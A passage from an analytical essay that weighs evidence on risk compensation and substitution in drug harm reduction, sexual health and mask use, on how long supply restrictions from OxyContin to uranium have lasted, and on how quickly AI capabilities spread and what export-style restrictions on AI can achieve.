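Peet and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed because they ignored Narcan, but this cannot be the whole explanation, since two studies using only data from before Narcan linked access laws to fewer deaths. *With a Little Help from My Friends*, by Rees and colleagues (2017), used data from 1999 to 2014 and linked the laws to a 9% to 11% fall in opioid deaths. McClellan and colleagues (2018), whose abstract Drug Policy Facts reproduces, also studied the years to 2014. They found 14% fewer overdose deaths in states with access laws and no significant relationship between the laws and non-medical opioid use. Different definitions of an access law may account for some of the disagreement, since Peet and colleagues count only laws that let pharmacists supply naloxone without an individual prescription.

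Studies of programmes that give naloxone directly to drug users don't depend on whether a law changed the supply. The review *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* describes a Massachusetts study that compared communities by how many people they had trained to respond to an overdose. Compared with communities that had trained nobody, death rates were 27% lower in those that had trained a few people and 46% lower in those that had trained more than 100 per 100,000. The study adjusted for demographics and drug use, but communities that organise such training may differ in other ways. If naloxone saves lives and risk compensation is small, we would expect death rates to be lower where more people are trained, as they were here.

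### Injecting before and after naloxone training

None of these studies observed individual drug users. *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023) did so in Melbourne, where researchers conduct roughly yearly interviews with a group of people who inject drugs. The abstract describes a study of 1,328 people, which is the size of the whole group, but the analysis covers only the 189 who were interviewed both before and after their first naloxone training. It compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones, so lasting differences between people cannot distort the result.

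After adjustment for income, housing, drug treatment and other changes, people injected 9% less often after the training, but the data were reasonably compatible with anything from 31% less to 20% more (the 95% confidence interval). The estimated changes in opioid injections, sedative use and using drugs alone were also close to zero.

The study found no detectable change, which is weaker than finding no change, so it does not rule out compensation. If injecting actually rose by 20%, the unfavourable end of the range, the break-even calculation implies that naloxone would have to cut the risk of death per injection by about 17% to keep deaths from rising.

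Another weakness is that the interviews could easily miss a brief spell of riskier injecting. They asked about the previous seven days and could take place months after the training, by which time some participants might have used or lost their kit. Participants also had to report their own drug use to an interviewer.

There are reasons to expect naloxone to have only a small effect on risk-taking. People who have overdosed cannot give themselves naloxone, so it protects them only if someone else is there. Naloxone can also bring on withdrawal, which users find so unpleasant that many are reluctant to give the drug to others. However, Colledge-Frisby and colleagues mention interviews in which some Americans in residential treatment said that they or their friends had taken more risks because naloxone was available. A few people can do this without noticeably changing the average level of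 risk-taking. An earlier review by Tse and colleagues found five studies of heroin use after people received naloxone, and none showed an increase, though few of the studies in the review had adjusted for other influences.

### Syringe exchange and infection

Syringe exchange has a longer record. *Effectiveness of needle and syringe Programmes in people who inject drugs* (Fernandes, Cary and colleagues, 2017) examined 13 systematic reviews that together covered 133 relevant studies from 1989 to 2012. It concluded that the programmes reduce HIV transmission and risky injecting, with mixed results for hepatitis C, but rated only two of the reviews as having a low risk of bias. The best review of HIV pooled ten studies and found 34% less transmission among people who used the programmes, though the confidence interval just included no effect.

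The most striking result on behaviour comes from Turner and colleagues, who combined individual data from 2,143 people in Britain. They compared people receiving "full harm reduction" (a clean needle for every injection plus treatment with a substitute such as methadone) with people receiving less. Those receiving full harm reduction had about half the odds of sharing needles (odds ratio 0.52, interval 0.32 to 0.83) and injected about 21 fewer times a month. Both figures rely on self-reports. More importantly, the substitute treatment is meant to replace injecting, so the drop in injections is weak evidence about the effect of clean needles alone.

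Better evidence on that question comes from a 2006 Institute of Medicine report, which Fernandes and colleagues summarise. Of 18 studies that followed people over time, 13 found less needle sharing. Of the five that reported how often people injected, one found a decrease and four found no difference. Nearly all of the programmes studied also offered education, condoms or referrals to treatment, but if free needles made people inject much more, some of those five studies should have found an increase.

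Some studies did find worse outcomes among people who used needle exchanges. In Montreal and Vancouver in the 1990s, exchange users were more likely to become infected with HIV than other drug users. A later review of seven North American studies found a 62% higher risk of hepatitis C. Fernandes and colleagues attribute much of this to who used the exchanges rather than to the exchanges themselves. The Canadian programmes attracted people who injected cocaine, often many times a day, while less marginalised users could buy clean needles at a pharmacy. The programmes also limited the number of needles each person could take. After the Canadian cities expanded their programmes and relaxed the limits, follow-up studies no longer found a higher risk.

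### Syringe exchange and overdose

Those studies mostly concern infection and predate fentanyl. *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (Packham, 2022) also examines overdose deaths. It compares 79 American counties where 86 programmes opened between 2009 and 2016 with counties that had none. Packham's preferred model also controls for anything that affected a whole state in a given year.

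In that model, HIV diagnoses fell by 15.4%, or about one case per county per year. Summaries of the paper usually quote the abstract's figure of "up to 18.2 percent", which is Packham's largest estimate and comes from a model that first removes earlier trends. Two of her four main models showed smaller falls that could be due to chance. Opioid deaths rose by 21.6%, or 2.1 more deaths per 100,000 people, compared with an average of 9.8. This result was more stable than the HIV result. Packham tried 105 versions of the analysis, and opioid deaths rose in all of them, with a statistically significant rise in 76. Deaths from alcohol and traffic accidents did not rise, which is evidence against a general decline in the health or prospects of these counties.

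Packham also reports in the abstract that the effects were largest in rural counties and in those that opened programmes after fentanyl arrived, but the paper's figures support this only weakly. Rural counties had 2.5 additional deaths per 100,000, which is statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and urban counties had 1.4, which is not significant. Both estimates are so uncertain that the true effects could be equal. The overall result came mainly from counties that opened programmes in 2013 or later, but there were only 24 early counties to compare with 55 late ones.

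Packham suggests several reasons for the additional deaths. Free supplies make injecting cheaper, people who meet at an exchange may introduce each other to new sources of drugs, and a new programme may signal that the police will be lenient. Only some of this is risk compensation, because someone who finds a fentanyl dealer through an acquaintance from the exchange is not responding to the safety of a clean needle.

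The size of the effect also makes it unlikely that people were just injecting more often. If injections were no more dangerous than before, a 21.6% rise in deaths would require 21.6% more injections across the county. If a third of the county's users visited the exchange and accounted for the whole increase, they would have to inject about 65% more often. The earlier studies of individuals found no increase close to that. A move to stronger drugs is more plausible, since it could raise deaths without more injections.

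McKenna, who reviewed the paper for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, proposes that fentanyl led to both the rise in deaths and the opening of the programmes. Fentanyl reached counties at different times, and health workers who saw it arrive may have used it to argue for a syringe programme. Deaths would then have risen after the opening whether or not the programme had any effect. Packham shows that opioid deaths in the two groups of counties followed similar trends before the openings, but this does not exclude McKenna's explanation if fentanyl and the programme arrived at about the same time. Adjusting for statewide changes in each year does not exclude it either, because fentanyl also spread unevenly within states. Packham also compared counties with their immediate neighbours, which should reduce the problem, and deaths still rose.

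McKenna also worries that the data omit programmes that opened and then closed, but Packham found only two closures. She adds that some programmes may have operated unofficially before their recorded opening, though this would blur the estimate more than inflate it. She also points out that programmes in those years may have lacked naloxone and fentanyl test strips. If so, Packham's finding may not apply to current programmes.

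Packham's study is therefore a warning about opening exchanges without other services when the drug supply is becoming more lethal. It is much weaker evidence that clean needles make people reckless. McKenna offers no data showing that fentanyl reached these counties first, so the dispute over its timing remains open. Closures could help to test Packham's result, which implies that closing a programme should reduce overdose deaths, but so far there are only projections. *New Study Projects Thousands of Preventable Deaths* (Pieters, 2026) reports on a model in which cuts of 11% to 80% in funding for American programmes cause up to 39,600 additional deaths over five years, 15,600 of them from overdoses. That result depends on the assumption that the programmes prevent overdoses, which is the point in dispute.

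British Columbia tried a more radical policy, a "safer supply" programme that gave people prescribed opioids to replace street drugs. *Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses*, a study in JAMA Health Forum, compared hospital admissions there with those in other provinces. The study linked the programme to 33% more admissions for opioid overdoses, and to 58% more once the province had also decriminalised possession, according to SAM, an advocacy group that opposes drug legalisation (*"Safer supply" in Canada linked to an increase in opioid overdose hospitalizations*, 2025). One province is a small sample, and its drug supply may have changed for other reasons. Unlike naloxone and clean needles, the programme also provides a drug that people enjoy and can sell, so it could increase use even if nobody felt any safer.

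### HIV drugs and vaccines

Sexual health research includes randomised trials, which drug policy research mostly lacks. Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medication that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. It doesn't protect against other sexually transmitted infections, so those infections should increase if people who take it stop using condoms.

*Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau, 2020) cites a review of trials of PrEP, medication taken to prevent HIV. The review, done for the US Preventive Services Task Force, found no significant difference in other sexually transmitted infections between people assigned to PrEP and people assigned to a placebo or nothing. Syphilis was 8% more common with PrEP, gonorrhoea 7% more common and chlamydia 3% less common. Two trials that combined bacterial infections found 14%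 more with PrEP, with a confidence interval from 3% fewer to 34% more. An earlier review of observational studies did find risk compensation, but Mantzari and colleagues prefer the trials because they are less prone to bias.

A placebo trial is a poor test of risk compensation, although preferring such trials would be right for most medical questions. Participants do not know whether they are taking the real drug, and someone who feels protected by a pill will feel equally protected by a placebo. Any change in condom use should therefore appear in both groups and cancel out when they are compared. Trials that compare PrEP with no pill avoid this problem, but pooling them with placebo trials dilutes any effect they show. Observational studies follow people who know they are protected, but those people may have chosen PrEP because they already intended to use condoms less. Given these weaknesses,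 the disagreement between the two reviews does not show that compensation is absent.

The evidence is clearer for the HPV vaccine, which protects against a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. A review of 20 studies found no sign that vaccination leads to riskier sex, and vaccinated people were less likely to have unprotected sex. The vaccine probably did not cause that difference, since people who accept vaccination may be more cautious to begin with. Their caution could also hide a small increase in risky behaviour caused by the vaccine. A large increase would be surprising, though, because few people decide whether to use a condom by thinking about a cancer that might develop decades later.

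For HIV treatment, by contrast, Doleac and Mukherjee cite a 2006 study by Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman, who estimated that treating people with HIV more than doubled their number of sexual partners and contributed to a large increase in new infections. Here, too, some of the increase would happen without any change in attitude to risk, because the drugs made people well enough to have sex. Unlike PrEP, the treatment mainly benefited people who were already infected, while their new partners bore much of the added risk, so the break-even increase in risky behaviour is lower.

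### The proposal to bury the theory

Mantzari and colleagues wrote during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when some health authorities feared that masks would make people careless. They argue that the idea of risk compensation has done more harm than risk compensation itself, because opponents can use it to delay measures that work. Besides PrEP and the HPV vaccine, they point to reviews of bicycle helmets, ski helmets and male circumcision to prevent HIV, none of which found convincing evidence of riskier behaviour. An earlier critic had written that the theory no longer needed refuting, and Mantzari and colleagues conclude that it should now be abandoned.

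Six randomised trials of masks, covering 2,042 households, student residences and pilgrims' tents, also measured hand hygiene. People with masks did not wash their hands less in any of the trials, and in two they reported washing them more.

Hand washing is easy to measure, but a feeling of safety should affect distancing more, because people give up much more by staying away from friends and restaurants than by spending a few seconds washing their hands. None of the six trials measured distancing. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, later used mobile phone location data to compare American states and counties before and after they required masks. People under a mask order spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more often. Reopening may explain part of this change, because local authorities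 may have issued mask orders just as they were reopening businesses, and the study's statistical controls may not fully account for that. Still, the study is evidence of risk compensation across a population, and Mantzari and colleagues had said there was no convincing evidence of this.

Yan and colleagues could not say whether the additional outings cancelled the benefit of the masks. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people stood nearer to someone in a mask, but that the compensation was at best partial. The paper also distinguishes risk compensation from Wilde's risk homeostasis, while Mantzari and colleagues combine the two in their definition. Evidence against Wilde's theory does not refute the weaker claim that people take somewhat more risk when they feel safer.

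Elsewhere in the article, Mantzari and colleagues claim more carefully that some people may compensate, but probably not enough to make a population worse off. The evidence supports this claim much better than it supports abandoning the theory. Whether the claim holds for a particular measure depends on how well that measure works, so there is still reason to keep checking.

### The size of the response

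The confidence intervals show how much risk compensation is consistent with the results of the better studies. The last column of this table uses the break-even calculation to give the reduction in harm per act that would offset the increase at the upper end of each interval.

| Measure and behaviour | Estimated change | Upper end of interval | Reduction in harm per act needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|---|
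| Naloxone training: all injections | −9% | +20% | 17% |
| Naloxone training: opioid injections | −5% | +23% | 19% |
| PrEP: syphilis | +8% | +18% | 15% |
| PrEP: combined bacterial infections | +14% | +34% | 25% |

The infections are only a rough proxy for condomless sex, and placebo trials understate how much people change their behaviour. Even so, a measure that removes half the danger would reduce harm overall despite any of the increases in the table. One that removes a tenth might not, and the studies are too small to rule out an increase large enough to offset that smaller benefit.

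A study can find no change in behaviour without showing that a policy works. Alexeev found that the early naloxone laws did not increase emergency admissions, and Peet and colleagues found that they did not reduce deaths from non-synthetic opioids. Both findings are consistent with the laws having had little effect at all. A policy can also save lives while making some people less careful. Deaths fell after Narcan became available, and they would have fallen even if some users had become less careful, as long as the spray saved more people than the carelessness killed. Counting deaths can therefore show whether naloxone saves lives, but researchers have to observe behaviour to learn whether naloxone changes it, because deaths combine the two effects.

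An increase in risky behaviour matters most when a measure reduces one kind of harm and leaves another untouched. Naloxone can offset the harm from some additional injecting because it makes each injection less likely to kill. A clean syringe prevents infection but does nothing about the dose inside it. If syringe exchanges led people to inject 5% more often, overdose deaths would rise by about 5%, and the programme would be worthwhile only if the infections it prevented outweighed those deaths. PrEP similarly prevents HIV but not syphilis. For measures like these, even a small increase in risky behaviour does some harm, and a study that counts only the harm they were designed to prevent will miss it.

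## What happens when supply is restricted

People respond to restrictions as well as to protection. When a product becomes harder to get, some people give it up, some find another supplier, and some move to a different product. The last two responses are called substitution. Prevention, like providing naloxone or clean syringes, therefore succeeds only if total harm is lower after people have adjusted.

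The break-even calculation has a counterpart here. Suppose a restriction makes some people give up a product, and a fraction s of them switch to a substitute that does k times as much harm. Total harm rises if

s > 1 / k

If the substitute is no more harmful than the original, switching to it cannot raise total harm above its level before the restriction. If the substitute is three times as harmful, the restriction increases total harm when more than a third of the people who gave up the original switch to it.

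### OxyContin and heroin

Purdue Pharma introduced the painkiller OxyContin in the United States in 1996. Each pill held a large dose of the opioid oxycodone, meant to enter the body over 12 hours, but anyone who crushed it could snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original pill and replaced it with one that turned gummy when crushed. The price stayed the same, and patients who swallowed the pill whole got the same relief.

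Replacing the old OxyContin pill with one that was harder to misuse worked as a restriction. No other producer could supply the old pill, and within 16 months it made up less than 1% of OxyContin prescriptions. Some users found ways to defeat the new pill, but in a national survey, misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Over the same years, deaths involving heroin more than tripled, after hardly changing for a decade.

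*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) tested whether the new OxyContin pill introduced in 2010 caused the rise in heroin deaths. If it did, heroin deaths should have risen most in states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Before 2010, a state's heroin deaths had almost no relationship to its OxyContin misuse. Afterwards, each percentage-point reduction in misuse due to the new pill was associated with 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Applied to the whole country, that would account for up to 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The effect on deaths from other opioids was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and total overdose deaths did not change.

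States were also adopting other measures against opioids at the time, such as prescription databases, which could have contributed to the rise in heroin deaths. But Alpert and colleagues showed that misuse of OxyContin predicted the rise, while misuse of painkillers in general did not. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids that the government tracks showed a similar downturn.

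Florida was also closing "pill mills", clinics that prescribed and sold opioids on the spot, often to people from other states. Most of that crackdown came a year later, and Evans and colleagues calculate that it explains at most a quarter of the rise in heroin deaths in states whose residents had used the clinics. Heroin use was also growing slightly before 2010, as other critics point out, but that doesn't explain why deaths accelerated so suddenly.

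Evans and colleagues concluded that for each opioid death the new pill prevented, there was one additional heroin death. This could happen even though fewer people were misusing drugs, because heroin is more dangerous. By their rough figures, about 0.15% of people who misuse painkillers die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. Heroin is therefore about 3.3 times as deadly, so deaths rise if more than 30% of those who give up painkillers switch to it. In a survey of 153 OxyContin users that Alpert and colleagues cite, a third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of those had chosen heroin. Only 3% had stopped taking drugs altogether. The comparison is imperfect because the people surveyed were probably heavier users whose risk was already above average, but it makes a one-for-one exchange of deaths plausible.

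Combined deaths from heroin and other opioids fell only in states where many people had used oxycodone but heroin was scarce. Whether the pill saved lives depended on which other drugs people could buy.

Evans and colleagues could follow only the first few years. They thought deaths might eventually fall as fewer people became addicted, but estimated that this would save only about 120 lives a year. Later evidence suggests the opposite. NBER's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation* (2020) summarises a study by Powell and Pacula with data to 2017. States with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 had larger increases in heroin deaths at first, then in fentanyl deaths from about 2013, and also in deaths involving cocaine. Powell and Pacula infer that the new pill enlarged the illegal market, which later supplied fentanyl to the same places. This is less certain than the short-run result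 because other differences between states have more time to affect deaths over seven years. One such difference is fentanyl's uneven spread, which also complicated Packham's study of syringe exchanges.

### Methamphetamine and its ingredients

The OxyContin case shows only how users respond to restricted supply, because the drug had a single producer. Attempts to stop methamphetamine production show how producers respond. Methamphetamine producers have traditionally needed ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are made through a complex industrial process. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, reporting on an investigation by The Oregonian, lists only four countries with factories that made ephedrine powder: Germany, the Czech Republic, India and China. Ephedrine therefore looks like a good target for restriction, since it has so few sources.

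In mid-1995 the US authorities shut down a company that was diverting the chemicals used to make methamphetamine to illegal laboratories. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests nearly did so within 18 months.

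Methamphetamine users do not seem to have switched to other hard drugs during the shortage. Hospital admissions for heroin and cocaine stayed level, although alcohol admissions increased slightly and marijuana arrests rose. The shortage therefore reduced harm while it lasted, unlike the new OxyContin pill in most places. A likely reason is that heroin is a close and cheap substitute for oxycodone, while methamphetamine users had no substitute as close.

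*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes how methamphetamine producers moved to whatever the latest law had left out. A 1988 law covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder but not in tablets, and a 1993 law added ephedrine tablets. Laws in 1996 and 2000 tightened the limits on other medicines but exempted blister packs, and producers began extracting the chemicals from ordinary cold remedies. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted these remedies too, by limiting how much a customer could buy and making shops keep the packets out of reach.

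The states acted at different times, so Dobkin and colleagues could compare them. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. Prices, positive drug tests and drug arrests showed no detectable change, apparently because Mexican producers made up the difference. Having fewer laboratories is still a benefit, since laboratories produce toxic waste. But the laws made it harder for people with colds to buy medicine, without detectably reducing drug use.

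Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 precursor regulations, most of them aimed at methamphetamine, and judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. Some of the failures targeted chemicals that producers were not using, and others affected only small laboratories or left another source open. One study in the review estimates that imports offset 62% to 83% of the considerable rise in methamphetamine prices that the American cold-medicine laws would otherwise have caused.

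The effective measures worked for between a few months and at least seven years. The longest-lasting was a 2006 US rule on sodium permanganate, a chemical used to make cocaine. Producers had been replacing potassium permanganate with it because potassium permanganate was already controlled. After the rule, the price of cocaine in the United States doubled, and the share of people who had used it in the past year fell by 32%, with little recovery by the end of the data. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that cocaine and heroin producers have fewer alternative chemicals than methamphetamine producers and cannot relocate as easily.

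This result calls for caution. One research team produced the estimates for price, purity and use, and Giommoni and colleagues want to see them confirmed elsewhere. All the world's cocaine comes from South America, so a real shortage should also have appeared in other countries. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* describes this effect and the other known large drops in drug supply as temporary, and says nobody is sure why those drops happened when similar efforts had failed.

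Restricting a drug's ingredients can change who supplies it, even if the restriction fails. Small producers dominated the Czech methamphetamine market until the government limited sales of medicines containing the ingredients in 2009. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found no fall in arrests or poisonings, but organised crime became more involved. If only determined and well-connected people can get around a restriction, it may leave the business to them.

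### Encryption

Unlike chemicals, software can be copied at no cost. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Officials feared that criminals would use it to hide their communications from the police. American companies needed a licence to export strong encryption, under rules written for weapons. The government also proposed that products include a "backdoor" through which it could read private messages. It opened a criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann, a programmer who had released a free encryption program called PGP, but never charged him.

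Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, use this history as a warning about restricting AI. Encryption methods are mathematics, and protesters printed the code for one well-known version on T-shirts. Border guards could not stop code that short from leaving the United States, and programmers abroad needed only to read it to use the method. Court rulings and executive decisions together ended the controls. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

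Pressure to end the controls came from legitimate users as well as from leaks. Businesses and ordinary people wanted secure communication, so each year of restriction hurt them, while a criminal who wanted strong encryption could get it anyway. Kapoor and Narayanan do not estimate how much criminals gained once everyone had it, so officials may have been right to worry, but the case shows that restriction could do little to prevent what they feared. Encryption is also mainly protective, whereas a tool that finds flaws in other people's software has more offensive uses, so releasing it is less clearly beneficial.

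### Enriched uranium

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a lasting restriction. The basic physics has been public for decades, but a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the system for controlling these materials as an export cartel. Its members supply nuclear material to countries that want energy and withhold it from those that want weapons. Such a cartel works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere.

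Nuclear non-proliferation has a good but imperfect record. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine have them. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, while South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. It is hard to say how much the restrictions limited the spread, because many countries that could have built a bomb had allies to protect them or did not want one, and there is no comparison group.

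The physical bottleneck made these restrictions enforceable, but enforcing them has still taken great effort. Kapoor and Narayanan list the treaty, an international inspection agency, and decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, more than half a century after the treaty was signed.

### When restriction lasts

| Restriction | Way around it | How long the effect lasted |
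|---|---|---|
| New OxyContin pill, 2010 | Heroin | Misuse stayed lower, but deaths did not fall |
| Closure of a methamphetamine ingredient supplier, 1995 | Other suppliers | 4 months for price, about 18 for most other measures |
| State limits on cold medicines, 2004–2006 | Imports from Mexico | No measurable effect on price or use |
| Sodium permanganate rule, 2006 | No easy replacement known | At least 7 years, on disputed evidence |
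| Encryption export controls, 1990s | Copying, or writing the software abroad | Abandoned |
| Nuclear nonproliferation | A secret or openly defiant enrichment programme | Decades, with exceptions |

The restrictions that lasted were on inputs that people could not do without and could not easily make. But an essential input can become replaceable. Methamphetamine producers needed ephedrine until other methods became worth the trouble. According to the US Department of Justice, Mexican restrictions on ingredients reduced the American methamphetamine supply in 2007 and early 2008, but by late 2008 traffickers had found new smuggling routes, unrestricted derivatives and other production methods. Chemists now design ingredients to fall outside the rules. Brookings (2024) gives the wide choice of replacement chemicals as one reason synthetic drugs are harder to control than plant-based drugs.

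Having few suppliers helps only if new ones cannot easily appear. Methamphetamine supply was so concentrated in 1995 that closing a single company tripled the price, but others replaced it quickly and the price fell back to its earlier level in four months. Before relying on a bottleneck, a government therefore needs to know how many suppliers there are and how long it would take to replace them. Suppliers in other countries also matter, as the American cold-medicine laws and the Czech rules showed.

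Policymakers who restrict one product also have to consider what people would use instead. The supply of the old OxyContin pill was almost completely cut off, but total deaths did not fall. Closing off a substitute in advance can help. A 2005 American rule on chemical mixtures that could be used to make heroin had no measurable effect, but Giommoni and colleagues point out that producers were using the pure chemical at the time. The rule may have removed a substitute they would have turned to later. Researchers who look only for an immediate effect would count such a measure as a failure.

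Enforcement also depends on detecting violations. Enriching uranium takes specialised equipment and buildings that inspectors and satellites can look for, even if they sometimes find them late, whereas copying a file leaves no such trace. The restriction also has to remain tolerable to everyone else for years. Few people have an ordinary use for highly enriched uranium, but nearly everyone who uses the internet relies on encryption.

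Published software meets almost none of these conditions, because anyone who has a copy can supply more. The chips and expertise needed to build the next model come closer to meeting them, and governments have concentrated their controls on those inputs.

### What a temporary interruption is worth

A restriction that lasts only a few months can still be worthwhile, but its value depends on whether it prevents harm or only delays it. Drug use does harm continuously, so someone who avoided an overdose during the 1995 shortage would not necessarily have one later. If hospital admissions fell by half and then climbed back steadily over 18 months, the shortage prevented about as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months. People whom the shortage kept from becoming addicted may have benefited for much longer.

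Restricting supply can delay a planned attack without preventing it. If a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network has to wait six months for a capable tool, he can break in six months later. The delay prevents the attack only if, in the meantime, he loses interest, the police catch him, or the hospital repairs the flaw he would have used. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes the same point about export controls. They give the country that imposes them time before competitors catch up, and whether they are worthwhile depends on how the country uses that time.

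Kapoor and Narayanan think that this favours resilience over nonproliferation. They argue that if restriction can gain only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for when that time ends. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, but they worry about relying on delay. Nonproliferation depends on a single barrier, so one breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if nobody had invested in other defences. This resembles the moral hazard argument, except that a restriction, rather than a safety measure, makes people careless. Kapoor and Narayanan give no example of this happening, so for now their version has less evidence behind it than the original argument, which has studies on both sides.

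The drug evidence more directly supports a related worry, that an interruption in supply can end and leave the market worse than it was. If Powell and Pacula are right, the dealers who supplied heroin to former OxyContin users were still selling when fentanyl arrived, and the deaths that followed outnumbered any that the new pill had prevented.

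## How fast AI capabilities spread and what restrictions can do

The computing power needed to build an AI model of a given ability falls steeply every year, so a restriction that keeps an AI capability in a few hands has to become stricter to keep working. By contrast, a nuclear bomb needs about as much enriched uranium today as it did when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

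Developers have tended to use more computing power each year to train the best models, but matching an older model takes less and less because researchers keep finding better algorithms and training data. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured this decline for AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019, researchers could reach AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation, so the amount needed had halved about every 16 months.

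For language models the fall seems to be much faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on the computation F used to train it:

C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much capability improves with more computation, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability C with exp(Δb / k) times less computation. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of the same generation share a training recipe. The average estimate of k was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297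 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $17 million after one year, $2.8 million after two and $0.5 million after three, even if computing power got no cheaper. The cost would fall from a sum that few organisations can spend on one model to one that a small company can raise.

Over the same period the best models improved by 0.55 units of capability a year, and better algorithms account for only about 0.3 of that. By the same formula, the rest implies that leading developers increased their training computation four- to fivefold every year. The computation needed to train the best model can therefore rise while the computation needed to reach any existing level of ability falls.

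The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because k differs between the three Llama generations.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Basis for the estimate | Cost of a $100 million run after two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Llama 2 | $6.3 million | $1.6 million |
| 6 times | Average of three generations | $2.8 million | $0.5 million |
| 20 times | Llama 3.1 | $250,000 | $12,500 |

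Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, which is far above earlier estimates, but they found no good reason to exclude it. Their estimates range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall each year.

Later models make the bottom of that range hard to believe. The open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on the general capability index of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much computation to train, but its estimate for GPT-5's training computation is speculative, and one pair of models proves little about a trend. Developers can also save computation by training on a stronger model's answers, an effect Ho and colleagues tried to exclude by leaving out models trained that way.

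These costs cover only the final training run. A newcomer must also pay for staff, data and failed experiments. But someone who downloads an open-weight model pays for none of this, and the hardware to run one is getting cheaper too. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner bases her argument about restrictions on these two trends. She distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government with a frontier target wants to know or limit who builds the most advanced models, whatever those models can do at the time, so it can concentrate on the few organisations with the largest data centres. A government with a fixed-capability target wants to keep a particular ability,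 such as helping a novice attack the power grid, away from people who would misuse it. It might begin by watching the same few organisations, but within a few years it would have to watch thousands of smaller ones.

Toner points out that efforts to prevent terrorism and crime need to target a fixed level of capability. A model that can help a novice make smallpox is no less dangerous because better models exist. Some people reply that the frontier matters most, since defenders with the best models can protect everyone against weaker ones. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases.

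Toner calls the time before a frontier capability becomes widely available an adaptation buffer. Restrictions can lengthen it by delaying diffusion. Better forecasting also helps, because people can start preparing before the capability arrives. She thought preparation for biological misuse should already have begun when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats.

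### How far behind open-weight models are

The best evidence on how long the adaptation buffer lasts comes from tests that match each open-weight model with an older closed model of similar ability. AISI published such a comparison for cybersecurity in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

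AISI also tested models on simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out an entire attack. The main test is the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than another closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best even when it was new.

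AISI's headline gap of four to seven months is for the best open model. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI puts less weight on the simulated networks because it has only a few of them. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

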